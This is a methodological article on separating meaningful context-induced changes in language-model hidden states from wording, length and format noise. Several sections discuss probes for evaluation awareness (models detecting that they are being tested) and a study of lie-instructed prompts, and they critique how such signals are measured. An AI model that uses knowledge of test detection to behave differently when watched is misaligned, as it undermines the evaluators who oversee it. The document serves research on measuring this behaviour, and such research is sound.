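# Telling Meaningful Context-Induced Representation Shifts from Noise in Language Models

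## Why any prompt changes a model's internal state, and what counts as noise

A language model turns a prompt into an answer through many intermediate vectors, which are long lists of numbers called its activations or internal state. To learn how a model processes a piece of context, such as an instruction, a statement about the user, or a hint that the conversation is a test, researchers often give it the same questions under two contexts and compare the vectors. They may conclude from the difference that the model represents the user differently, or that it has recognised the test.

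A model's internal vectors differ between practically any two prompts, including two that mean the same thing. An extra comma is enough to change them. So a study has to show that the context changed the internal state in some way that an irrelevant change would not have. Researchers on language models have borrowed many of the statistical methods that neuroscientists developed for comparing patterns of brain activity. But brain recordings are noisy in a way that language models are not, so a borrowed test can be meaningless when applied to a language model.

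### Tokens, layers and hidden states

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, its embedding. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. For the decoder-only transformer, the design of the GPT models and many others, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the update that layer $l$ makes at token position $i$. In slightly different notation it is

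$$m_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{l}(h_1^{l-1},\dots,h_i^{l-1}), \qquad h_i^{l} = m_i^{l} + \mathrm{FFN}^{l}(m_i^{l}).$$

The attention block (Attn) gathers information only from the current token and the ones before it. The feed-forward block (FFN) then transforms the result. The vector $h_i^{l}$ is the hidden state at layer $l$ and position $i$. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state of the final token into probabilities for the next token.

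Both blocks add their output to the existing hidden state, so a hidden state is a running sum of the embedding and everything the earlier layers contributed. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They also point out that rotating the whole space and adjusting the weight matrices to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. A single coordinate of a hidden state therefore has no special meaning, and comparisons usually use distances and angles between whole vectors.

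Feed-forward blocks process each position separately (*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, 2026), so information moves between positions only through attention. Suppose two prompts end in the same question and differ only in the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the user's message. The final token is the same in both, though its position differs if one system prompt is longer. Any other difference in its hidden state must come from attention to earlier tokens. The final position is also the only one that has attended to the entire input, which is why reading the hidden state there is standard for decoder-only models, according to *Beyond Language* (2026).

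### Why "no difference" is an empty hypothesis

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in practically every model those contributions do not cancel out to leave the final state unchanged. The proof takes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their last-token states as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. A single setting of the weights that gives the prompts different last-token states rules out the first case. When the prompts differ before the last position, one such setting makes an attention head put nearly all its attention on the first token where they differ. Random initialisation therefore has probability zero of landing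 in the zero-volume set, and the proof also shows that gradient descent does not move the weights into it later.

The theorem applies to exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so experiments are needed to check whether it holds in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues drew 100,000 prompts from encyclopedia articles, web text and code and made about five billion pairwise comparisons. They found no two prompts with the same state in any model or layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.620 apart at the last, while the threshold for counting two states as identical was one millionth. Exceptions occur only if someone deliberately creates them, for example by giving two vocabulary items exactly the same embedding. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof to the model's output probabilities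 under the same assumptions, which would mean that different prompts also produce different output probabilities.

A significance test of the null hypothesis that two contexts give identical hidden states therefore tests a claim already known to be false. With enough precision, the test will always reject it, and the rejection carries no information about the context. A classifier that learns to tell two contexts apart from their hidden states has much the same problem, because those states encode the text of the prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues also reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, without error, from GPT-2 Small's hidden states at one layer across all positions. A successful classifier may have detected only that the prompts are worded differently.

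Running the same prompt twice on a fixed machine with a fixed batch size should give the same hidden states, because the forward pass, the computation that produces them and the output probabilities, repeats exactly under fixed conditions. The randomness that users notice in chatbots comes mostly from sampling, the later step that picks a token from those probabilities. A short script in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* performs one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor and checks that every result matches to the last bit. Changing the order of additions can alter the results, because floating-point arithmetic rounds at each step. That order can depend on the batch size, the number of prompts the hardware handles together, which varies with traffic on a commercial server.

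*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports effects that look much larger, but they come from long generated answers. Across 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size, the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on the AIME'24 mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points in the 16-bit format BF16 and zero in 32-bit arithmetic. In one example, the words "have" and "know" had probabilities of 46.65% and 46.64%. When two words are this close, rounding can change which one is chosen, and all the text after it then diverges. A hidden state taken from a fixed prompt, before the model generates anything, is not affected by this divergence. Rerun variation is still worth checking, but only as a routine test of the measurement.

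### Noise in a brain scan and noise in a model

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks brain activity through blood oxygen, and as in other brain imaging, both the instrument and the brain vary. Participants in *BOLD5000, a public fMRI dataset while viewing 5000 visual images* saw 113 pictures repeatedly, nearly all of them four times, and each viewing produced a different pattern of activity. Recordings of neurons are no steadier. *Representational dissimilarity metric spaces for stochastic neural networks* (2022) reports that the variance of the response to a stimulus is often larger than its mean. Neuroscientists can therefore define noise as the variation across repetitions of the same stimulus. *CNeuroMod-THINGS, a densely-sampled fMRI dataset for visual neuroscience* defines the noise variance at a point in the brain as the variance of its response over repetitions of one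 image, averaged over images.

If we apply that recipe to a language model, the noise variance is zero apart from rounding error, so every difference looks infinitely reliable. This result isn't exactly wrong, but it doesn't help with anything we wanted to learn about the model.

*Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (2023) models a network as a fixed function of an input drawn at random from some distribution, plus a noise term for variation between trials with the same input. A language model has no such variation, so it doesn't need the noise term. But its inputs can still be treated as random draws, so noise can still mean variation across inputs that are interchangeable for the purposes of the claim being tested.

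Which changes in a model's internal state count as noise depends on the claim. The claim that "the model represents the user as a beginner" is meant to hold however the prompt conveys that the user is a beginner, so differences caused by wording are noise. For someone studying how the words "novice" and "beginner" differ, those same differences are the finding.

Three sources of such variation matter in nearly every study of context: the wordings, the items (the questions or passages to which the researcher applies each context), and the analyst's own choices. Ignoring them is an old problem in psychology. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) retells a thought experiment that Herbert Clark used in 1973. One experimenter picks some nouns and verbs at random and finds that the nouns score higher on a language task, by a statistically significant margin. Another picks different nouns and verbs and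 finds the opposite, also by a statistically significant margin. The results conflict because both experimenters treated a small sample of words as if it included every word.

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) measured all three sources in a setting close to the present one. Noël wrote six ways of announcing that a prompt is an evaluation and six ways of presenting it as ordinary use, then wrapped identical task text in every pairing of the two. For each pair, he subtracted the mean activations of one side from those of the other to get a direction in activation space, which researchers take to represent the model's detection of a test. Two directions from the same pair of framings but separate halves of the items had a cosine of 0.9995 (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular), while two directions from different framings had a cosine of only 0.37. The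 items mattered little in this design because the task text stayed fixed. In another group's published prompts, where the task text varied, a direction built from a single item had a cosine of only 0.138.

Noël ran 12 versions of the analysis that all fitted the published descriptions but differed in choices such as which layers to include and whether to drop whitespace tokens. These analyst choices accounted for 27.5% of the variance in the final score, more than any other single component, and collecting more questions would not reduce the variance they cause.

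### An invented study: expert and beginner

In a hypothetical study, a system prompt describes the user as either an expert or a beginner. The researcher writes 10 wordings of each context, such as "The user is new to this subject" and "You are helping someone who has never studied this before" for the beginner. Each of the 20 system prompts goes before the same 40 questions, which makes 800 prompts. For each prompt, the researcher records the last token's hidden state, which has 4,096 dimensions, at one layer of the model. The shift is the difference between the hidden states for the same question under the two contexts, and the claim is that the model represents the user's level of knowledge.

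For question $q$ under context $c$ in wording $w$, write the hidden state as $h_{cwq} = \mu_{cq} + e_{cwq}$. Here $\mu_{cq}$ is the average over all the wordings of that context that the researcher might have written, and $e_{cwq}$ is the departure of this particular wording from the average. Nothing in the model is random. The departure counts as noise only because the researcher drew 10 wordings from a much larger stock. If the draws are independent, the expected squared distance between an expert state and a beginner state is

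$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_{Ewq} - h_{Bw'q}\rVert^2 = \lVert \mu_{Eq} - \mu_{Bq}\rVert^2 + V_{Eq} + V_{Bq},$$

where $V$ is the variance due to wording, summed over the 4,096 dimensions. With no true effect of context the first term vanishes and the other two stay. Two wordings of the beginner context lie an expected $2V_{Bq}$ apart, so if wording matters equally in both contexts, an expert prompt and a beginner prompt will look exactly as far apart as two beginner prompts.

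### Three questions to ask of a shift

A researcher can test whether a shift is larger than one caused by a harmless edit, whether it is stable across wordings and items, and whether it requires the computation the researcher claims. Passing each test supports a stronger conclusion than passing the one before.

The size of a change can be misleading, as an example from model outputs shows. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they only paraphrased a sentence in each question, it changed 14.1% of its answers, a statistically indistinguishable rate, so the first result alone doesn't show gender bias. They explain that no one can edit a variable such as gender on its own, because every edit also changes words, syntax and token statistics, and the model may be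 reacting to those. Judging the size of a shift therefore requires a paraphrase baseline, the distribution of shifts that meaning-preserving rewording causes.

Hidden states can also change for reasons unrelated to a prompt's meaning. In *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?*, Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy (2025) put task instructions or strings of random words in front of texts and trained classifiers on the resulting representations. Nearly any prefix, even random words, improved the classifier for BERT on toxicity and film-review data, while prefixes made it worse for GPT-2 on the same data. They found no consistent link between a prompt's relevance and its effect. All three models they tested are small and date from 2018 and 2019, so the pattern may not hold for current ones, but the random-word control is easy enough to run that similar studies should generally include it.

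A context could also have a real and consistent effect that is smaller than the effect of a typical paraphrase. If the departures of the 10 wordings point in unrelated directions, averaging over them cuts their variance to a tenth but leaves intact any shift that all 10 share. Yang and colleagues found such a case in a task of guessing occupations from biographies, where a test of direction detected a clear gender bias even though the effect was small. Stability is therefore separate from size, and a shift can pass a test of one and fail a test of the other.

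The evidence on stability is mixed. Noël's cosine of 0.37 suggests low stability, but *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) found more. It fitted transformations from the hidden states under one prompt to those under a reworded second prompt, then tested them on new inputs against the second prompt's original wording. The change was largely stable across rewordings at most layers in Llama3-8B-Instruct, but mainly in the deeper layers in LLaVA, a model that also takes images. The two results probably conflict less than they seem to, because *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* used close paraphrases of one request, whereas Noël's framings are different ways of conveying that a test is under way. A claim of stability across wordings therefore means little unless the researcher specifies the wordings. Noël anticipates the objection that his set of framings is artificially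 diverse, and replies that two published results with opposite signs both fall within the range it produces.

A shift can be large and stable without being what the researcher says it is. In the invented study, attention might simply carry traces of words like "new" and "never studied" to the last token, in every wording and for every question, without the model inferring anything about what the user knows. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found apparently significant brain activity because they had not corrected for the number of tests. The paper describes a similar result from a BERT model with random weights. A simple classifier trained on the model's activations for 300 film reviews predicted above chance whether a review was positive. More careful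 statistics would not remove every such result, because sometimes the error is to conclude that a model computes information because its activations carry it. Running the same analysis on a random-weight model exposes some of these errors. Noël exposed some another way, by showing that directions built to contain no information about evaluation still reproduced a substantial part of each published score.

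### The borrowed tools

To compute a cross-validated distance, researchers multiply difference vectors from separate parts of the data, so that noise the parts do not share averages out to zero instead of inflating the result. In a permutation test, they shuffle the labels "expert" and "beginner" many times and count how often the shuffled data give a result as large as the real one. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares whole tables of distances, such as the distances among the 40 questions under the expert context with those among the same questions under the beginner context. A noise ceiling is an estimate of the best score any hypothesis could reach, given how much the measured table varies between replications.

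In neuroscience, the replications are often people. Schütt and colleagues, in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, designed their version of RSA to generalise to new subjects and new stimuli at the same time. In the expert and beginner study, the 40 questions are the stimuli, but there is only one model, so the wordings have to serve as the subjects.

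## Choosing control prompts

The researcher in the expert and beginner study needs a control prompt to compare the shift with. A control prompt leaves out the claimed content but keeps some other property of the original, such as its length. If the real context moves the hidden state further than the control does, that property alone cannot explain the shift, but other differences between the two prompts still could. The table lists common controls for the sentence "The user is new to this subject".

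| Control | Example | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| No context | the question alone | an effect of the question | any added text might do the same |
| Random words | "gravel lend Tuesday mild spoon seven under" | an effect of extra tokens | fluent text may differ from gibberish |
| Shuffled tokens | "subject new the to user this is" | an effect of the vocabulary alone | the shuffled words may still carry the meaning |
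| Irrelevant sentence | "Rain fell." | an effect of any fluent addition | length and topic |
| Irrelevant text of equal length | "The shop is close to this station" | an effect of length and position | topic, or any mention of a user |
| Matched paraphrase | "The person is new to this topic" | an effect of rewording on this scale | format, and other features that always accompany the context |
| Content crossed with format | each context as a sentence and as a form field | an effect of format | anything else that differs between the contexts |

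### Removing or scrambling the context

Comparing a prompt that has context with one that has none doesn't separate the effect of the added text's meaning from the effect of a longer prompt, which gives the question's tokens more to attend to. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026), which encountered this problem when studying how worked examples in a prompt change the representations of 12 models, recommends also running random text of the same length. This requires one more forward pass per example. Without this control, a correlation between shift and behaviour can have the wrong sign. If examples distort representations, larger shifts should go with worse performance. After the correction for random text, the correlation between shift and performance on one task was instead +0.65, though this is weak evidence (p = 0.043).

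Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy, whose random prefixes improved BERT, compared 26 templates: five instructions for each of four tasks, five strings of random words, and the text with no prompt. They used probes, which are classifiers that test what information a representation contains. If instructions worked by preparing the representation for a task, a toxicity instruction should help a toxicity probe more than a random string such as "Spiky hospital aspiring tooth scale?" does. Of the three models, only BERT did significantly better with relevant prompts than with random ones, and not on topic classification. In other cases an irrelevant prompt helped or a relevant one did harm, so the effect of a prompt was not consistently linked to its relevance.

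Their random strings run from five to ten words and their instructions from two to thirteen, so the control doesn't match the instructions in length. A further experiment limits what can be concluded about shifts from the result. When they computed the instruction's embedding separately and averaged it with the embedding of each text, the differences between prompts vanished. Adding the same vector to every text's embedding moves all the points equally, so a probe trained on the moved points performs as before. But researchers comparing two contexts measure exactly this kind of uniform movement. A relevant prompt could therefore cause a large, consistent shift without improving any probe.

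Shuffling a prompt's words keeps its vocabulary, which random words do not, but it also keeps a surprising amount of meaning. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) scrambled the written reasoning from which models extract answers to the AIME 2025 mathematics problems. With the words in random order, scores stayed between 62% and 90%. With random words drawn at the original frequencies, scores fell below 3%, and shuffling individual tokens, which breaks words apart, lowered them almost as much. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) similarly found that shuffling word order barely changed which neurons were active in two small models.

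Word shuffling is a good test of whether word order matters, but a poor substitute for a prompt without content. From "subject new the to user this is", a model may still infer that somebody is new to something. If the real sentence moves the model's state no further than its shuffled version, that doesn't rule out that the shift reflects the user's knowledge, because the words may convey it in any order.

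### Irrelevant text and length

Length alone can produce much of an apparent effect. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) simulated Reddit comments whose content stayed the same on average while their length varied as in the real data. The simulation reproduced 78% of an effect the study had measured with DeBERTa embeddings. The study embedded whole comments, so the figure doesn't transfer to the last token of a chat model, but it is a good reason to match length.

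*Rift* (2026) used padding to control for prompt length. It compared prompts that told a model to lie with shorter, honest ones, using a measure of how many dimensions the hidden states fill. The lie prompts scored 1.489 times as high. When repeated "Note:" tokens brought the honest prompts to the same length, the ratio fell to 1.326, so a third of the excess had come from length. *Rift* attributes the remaining gap to deception, but that doesn't follow, because the lie prompts also contained role-play instructions, which the padding didn't control for. An instruction to play an honest character would have been a better control.

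Equal length also puts the final token at the same position in both prompts. *StateSwap* (2026) pads its instructions for this reason, and any study that reads the last token can do the same with almost no extra work.

The choice of filler still matters. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) replaced the reasoning an agent produces before trying to persuade another agent. The persuasion rate was 65.8% with the original reasoning, 62.3% with padding tokens of the same length and 70.9% with one conclusion sentence repeated. *PsyAgent* (2026) filled its control with profile text borrowed from other characters, matched in length to within three tokens on average, and warns that this text may add contradictory cues. For the expert and beginner study, "The user lives close to this station" is probably better than a sentence about a shop. It has the same number of words and also describes the user, but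 does not indicate what the user knows.

### Matching a paraphrase to the edit

A paraphrase changes the words of the context but keeps its meaning, which makes it the natural comparison for a small edit such as replacing "new to" with "expert in". Yang and colleagues justify this comparison with an idea from causal inference. An experiment on gender normally assumes that how the researcher sets gender doesn't affect the outcome, which is called treatment variation irrelevance. This assumption fails for text because swapping pronouns may have a different effect from writing "patient gender: female". They call such an edit a compound treatment because it never changes gender alone. Researchers can respond by narrowing the treatment to a single version, by showing that the effect is stable across many versions, or by estimating an average effect over versions. Yang and colleagues use a form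 of the last approach and measure the effect of changing the words without changing gender.

They first count the share of tokens that the targeted edit changes. A language model then makes up to 50 attempts to paraphrase the original so that the share of changed tokens is within half a percentage point of that target. If no attempt succeeds, they keep the closest one that doesn't exceed the target. Matching the share matters because larger paraphrases have larger effects. On one medical question, raising the share of changed tokens from 5% to 60% raised the rate of changed answers from 6% to 14%.

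For each prompt $p_i$, with targeted edit $p_i'$ and paraphrase $p_i''$, they compute

$$\Delta_i = d(p_i,p_i') - d(p_i,p_i''),$$

where $d$ measures how far apart the model's output probabilities are for the two prompts. A one-sided paired t-test then checks whether the mean of $\Delta_i$ exceeds zero. Pairing matters because some prompts are fragile under any edit, and the subtraction removes part of that fragility.

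The near-equal rates on the medical exam questions (14.9% and 14.1%) came from an 8-billion-parameter model. In a 70-billion-parameter model, both rates were lower, but the gender swap changed slightly but significantly more answers than the paraphrase did (7.4% versus 6.0%, p = 0.038).

Yang and colleagues also revisited MedPerturb, a benchmark whose creators had reported that models were sensitive to gender and writing style. They ran 120 tests, one for each combination of four kinds of edit, three yes-or-no questions about patient care, five measures and two models. Only five tests were significant after correction for multiple testing, and all five concerned colourful language, such as added exclamations, in the smaller model.

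The measured effect of colourful language depended heavily on the control. One baseline added a single irrelevant sentence to the start of each case, "A family member came with me to the appointment." When the question was whether the patient could manage at home, colourful language changed more answers than this sentence did, by 26 percentage points in the smaller model and 10 in the larger one. With matched paraphrases as the control, these differences fell to 17 and 2 points. Colourful rewriting changes about half the tokens in a typical case, far more than adding one sentence does.

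Their matching worked well for gender, where 196 of 200 paraphrases hit the target. For edits that changed more than 20% of tokens, only 43 of 196 paraphrases hit the target, and the rest changed too little. The baseline for the five significant results was therefore slightly too easy to beat, although half of the colourful paraphrases reached at least 97% of their target. The null results are weak for a different reason. A paraphrase of a medical case may alter its meaning, which widens the baseline, and 100 cases are too few to reveal a small effect. To show that the test could detect an effect, Yang and colleagues swapped gender and asked the smaller model whether the patient was male. Its answer changed 87% of the time, 84 percentage points more often than after a paraphrase. A study of hidden states should include a similar positive control.

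Two paraphrases with equal token counts can differ in their effects. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An et al., 2026) applied 32 kinds of rewording to benchmark problems and used a model to check that each rewording preserved the correct answer. Some kinds turned models' correct answers into wrong ones far more often than others, and these were largely the same kinds across the eight models tested. Rewordings that kept the problem's length did so least often. The baseline should therefore use the same kind of edit as the context, in the same part of the prompt. If the context is in the system prompt, the paraphrase should be there too, because rewording the question would change tokens much closer to the last position.

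Each layer needs its own baseline. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) found that paraphrases have dissimilar states in early layers and similar ones in the middle of the network, so the same context shift could look ordinary next to paraphrase shifts at layer 3 but large at layer 15. The baseline also depends on the measure. Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, tracked how many dimensions a prompt's token states fill at each layer and found that the profile, which is lowest in the middle layers, persisted when the prompt was rewritten. Paraphrase shifts can also be small enough for other shifts to exceed them. In *Representation Interventions Enable Lifelong Knowledge Memory Control in LLMs* (2025), paraphrased questions lay closer to the original than questions that shared its words but asked about something else.

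### The same test on hidden states

Yang and colleagues measured outputs, but their test carries over if a distance between hidden states replaces the divergence between output probabilities. For question $q$, let $B$ be a prompt with a beginner wording, $E$ the same prompt edited to describe an expert, and $B'$ a paraphrase of $B$ that changes as many tokens as the edit did. The paired difference is

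$$\Delta_q = \lVert h_q(E)-h_q(B)\rVert^2 - \lVert h_q(B')-h_q(B)\rVert^2.$$

If the wordings are independent draws, the earlier formula for expected distances gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_q] = \lVert \mu_{Eq}-\mu_{Bq}\rVert^2 + V_{Eq} - V_{Bq}.$$

The variances no longer cancel unless they are equal. If expert wordings vary more than beginner wordings, the mean is positive even when the context has no effect. If they vary less, a real effect can disappear. Paraphrasing both contexts solves this. With $E'$ as a paraphrase of $E$,

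$$D_q = \lVert h_q(E)-h_q(B)\rVert^2 - \tfrac12\lVert h_q(B')-h_q(B)\rVert^2 - \tfrac12\lVert h_q(E')-h_q(E)\rVert^2$$

has an expected value of exactly $\lVert \mu_{Eq}-\mu_{Bq}\rVert^2$, which is also what a cross-validated distance estimates.

Real control prompts are not independent draws. A paraphrase that changes two words shares most of its departure from the average with the original prompt, as does an expert prompt that differs by two words. This shared part cancels when the distance from the original is computed, and matching the size of the edits makes roughly the same amount cancel in each distance. If the paraphrase rewrote the whole system prompt while the expert edit changed two words, the baseline would be too large and could hide a real effect. Paraphrases much smaller than the expert edit could make an effect appear where none exists. Even with good matching, 40 questions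 under one set of wordings test only those wordings, so the researcher has to repeat the comparison with others.

Repeated sampling can't serve as a control in this test, because a fixed prompt always gives the same state. It can be used for outputs, but it is a lenient baseline. Yang and colleagues found 14 combinations of edit, question and model in which the answers changed more than resampling the same prompt would explain. Only two of these also exceeded the paraphrase baseline, though part of the gap may be due to the two tests using different statistics.

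### Small shifts in a consistent direction

Yang and colleagues detected a small but statistically clear gender bias in Qwen3-32B's occupation guesses. They took 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses, swapped the gendered terms, and recorded the log-odds that the model assigned to "professor" over "nurse". Gender swaps changed the model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrases did. But swapping a biography to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, with a p-value far below $10^{-20}$. The log-odds had a standard deviation of 15 to 20, so a shift of 0.5 almost never changed the answer.

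They found the direction by coding each swap to female as +1 and each swap to male as −1, then regressing the change in log-odds on the code. The data contained equal numbers of men and women, so if both kinds of swap pushed the model equally towards "professor", those pushes would cancel. The remaining effect depends on which way the gender changed.

The contrast between size and direction is sharper in high-dimensional hidden states. Suppose a paraphrase moves the state by a distance of 10 in a random direction among 4,096 dimensions. The movement along any one fixed direction has a standard deviation of $10/\sqrt{4096}$, or about 0.16. Now suppose the expert edit causes the same random movement plus a constant movement of 1 along a direction $u$. The total distance rises only from 10 to about 10.05, which few studies could detect, but the constant movement along $u$ is more than six standard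 deviations from zero, even for a single question.

Real paraphrases don't spread evenly over all dimensions, so the advantage will usually be smaller than in this example. The researcher also has to estimate $u$ from different questions and wordings than those used for the test, because any set of shifts points partly along its own average. After that, the quantity to test is

$$z_q = u^{\top}\bigl(h_q(E)-h_q(B)\bigr),$$

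for instance with a sign-flip test. A consistent direction can still come from something trivial. If every expert prompt is two tokens longer, all the shifts may share a component due to length. The researcher should project the control shifts onto $u$ as well, including those from irrelevant text of equal length.

### Crossing content with format

Paraphrasing a multiple-choice question normally produces another multiple-choice question. If all the prompts for one context are multiple-choice and all those for the other are chat messages, paraphrases won't separate the effects of context from those of format. Research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, has this problem because test prompts tend to have a recognizable format.

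*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) used evaluation and deployment prompts, each in both a rigid benchmark format and a free form. It trained two probes on last-token states from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The standard probe was trained only on benchmark-formatted evaluation prompts and free-form deployment prompts, as in earlier work, while the paired probe was trained on all four groups. The percentages below are the share of prompts in each group that each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24.

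| Group | Source | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, benchmark format | MMLU, ARC and GSM8K tests | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Evaluation, free form | first turns of MuTual dialogues | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Deployment, free form | first turns of ShareGPT chats | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Deployment, benchmark format | ShareGPT chats rewritten by DeepSeek-V3 | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe had clearly learned to detect format. It classified 94.5% of ordinary user requests as evaluations when they were formatted like benchmark questions, but rewriting the requests in an academic tone without the benchmark layout had almost no effect. Length was not the shortcut for this probe, because Devbunova had also matched the lengths of the two groups in its training data.

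It is less certain how far this extends to other models. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked models to explain why a prompt looked like a test. Surface cues such as format made up over 90% of the stated reasons in models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, but about 60% in models with 12 billion or slightly more. The stated reasons may not be the actual ones, but a single 8-billion-parameter model is still limited evidence about much larger ones.

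### What the paired probe may have learned

After paired training, the error on benchmark-formatted deployment prompts fell from 94.5% to 7.2%. A probe could produce the same numbers by recognising the datasets, without any information about whether the model thinks it is being tested, because both deployment groups in the table come from ShareGPT and neither evaluation group does. Devbunova instead concludes that the probe learned the underlying concept of context, and *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) also describes the result as a genuine context signal.

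The evaluation of the paired probe can't distinguish these explanations, because its test prompts were a random 20% of the same four groups. The perfect score on MuTual favours the dataset explanation. These prompts are the opening lines of dialogues, without the task that made them a test, and Devbunova calls them an approximation. They seem to contain nothing that could reveal an evaluation. They are also shorter than the other prompts, because she matched lengths only for the two groups in the standard contrast. In the benchmark format, only the deployment prompts had been rewritten by another model.

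Her test on safety benchmarks supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. Neither probe classed any prompt from AdvBench or HarmBench as evaluation, although both are evaluation datasets. This rules out the simplest shortcut, which is to class everything outside ShareGPT as evaluation. The result is consistent with a probe that recognises the particular datasets it was trained on, but it could also reflect a real context signal if the model represents harmful requests as sincere.

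Nayan and colleagues tested how well models' own answers distinguished evaluation from deployment on Devbunova's prompts, scoring 32 model runs by AUROC (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The best run reached 0.622, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model Devbunova had probed, reached 0.491. The model may hold information that it can't use in its answers, as Nayan and colleagues argue from other experiments. But on these prompts, a near-perfect probe and chance-level answers are also what one would expect if the probe had learned the prompts' source.

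An easy check is to train a probe on a meaningless grouping, with benchmark-formatted evaluation prompts and free-form deployment prompts in one class and the remaining two groups in the other. If hidden states were the sum of a format effect and a context effect, no linear probe could learn this grouping. If the four groups instead form four unrelated clusters, a linear probe can learn it about as easily as the meaningful grouping. High accuracy on both groupings would mean that the paired probe could have succeeded just by telling the datasets apart.

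A better remedy is to keep the source the same in both contexts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds its direction from 16 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair contain the same task and are similar in style, length and topic, but the framing of one suggests a test and the framing of the other suggests ordinary use. Differences in source therefore can't affect the direction through the training data. They can still affect the results when the researchers test the direction on separate datasets such as WildChat and GSM8K, which differ in format and subject as well as context. A fair test needs new tasks that each appear under both framings.

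The expert and beginner study avoids part of this problem because the same 40 questions follow every system prompt. Format could still separate the contexts if, for example, most expert wordings were long sentences and most beginner wordings were short notes. To test for this, the researcher can have one author write each context both as a sentence and as a profile field, such as "experience: none", and then estimate the direction $u$ from the sentences alone. If the profile fields shift the state along $u$ in the same way as the sentences, sentence format cannot be the reason.

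## Deciding how many wordings and questions to sample

Adding more questions does not make up for having too few wordings of a context, although questions are easier to get because benchmarks supply hundreds of them, while someone has to write each new wording. Suppose the researcher in the expert and beginner study puts "The user is new to this subject" and "The user is an expert in this subject" before 400 questions and finds nearly the same shift along $u$ every time. The result is reliable for those two sentences, but it is only one observation for a claim about experts and beginners in general, because the shift for every question, including any added later, reflects whatever is peculiar to those sentences, such as the word "new".

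The unit of replication is whatever a researcher must sample again to get new evidence for a claim. For a claim about a context, that unit is the wording. If the claim also covers questions outside the study, the researcher needs a sample of questions too.

### Clark's argument about language materials

Statisticians call a factor fixed if the study includes every case the claim is about, and random if the cases are a sample from a larger population. Clark's 1973 paper, *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*, criticised psychologists for treating samples of words as fixed, a mistake he illustrated with a thought experiment about nouns and verbs. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni found the same mistake in brain imaging in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* (2017). In 63 of the 100 experiments they reviewed, the claim clearly extended beyond the stimuli shown, but they knew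 of no such experiment that treated both participants and stimuli as random.

The mistake can produce many false positives. Forster and Dickinson's *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* found error rates at least ten times the intended rate in extreme simulated cases. Recruiting more participants makes the problem worse, because it shrinks the reported error without reducing the error from the choice of stimuli. When Westfall and colleagues simulated moderately variable stimuli, the correct analysis lowered the standardised effect by 17% with 16 participants and 64 stimuli, but by 67% with 64 participants and 16 stimuli. Similarly, in a study of context, adding questions under one wording shrinks the reported error without reducing the error from the choice of wording.

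*Can We Count on LLMs?* reports that GPT-4 correctly counted how often "mango" appeared in lists of 20 words in 48.2% of 500 trials. With the request reworded, it was right in 76.2% of another 500. The usual formula gives each figure a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, which accounts for the choice of lists but not the choice of wording.

In a crossed design, every wording goes with every question, much as Devbunova's two-by-two study crossed format with context. In a nested design, each wording has its own questions. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) describes the usual remedy for Clark's fallacy as a mixed-effects model, a regression that includes both fixed and random effects. But the model can't solve the problem in a study with only one wording, because one wording provides no information about how much wordings differ.

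### The variance of a mean shift

Let $z_{wq}$ be the shift along a fixed direction $u$ for question $q$ under wording $w$, where a "wording" now means a pair of sentences, one for each context. The shift has four parts:

$$z_{wq} = \mu + a_w + b_q + c_{wq}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over all the wordings and questions the claim covers. The term $a_w$ is the departure of one wording from that average and $b_q$ the departure of one question. The interaction $c_{wq}$ is what remains, for instance when a wording has an unusually strong effect on mathematics questions only. Call the variances of these three terms $\sigma_w^2$, $\sigma_q^2$ and $\sigma_{wq}^2$. In a crossed design with $W$ wordings and $Q$ questions, the mean shift has variance

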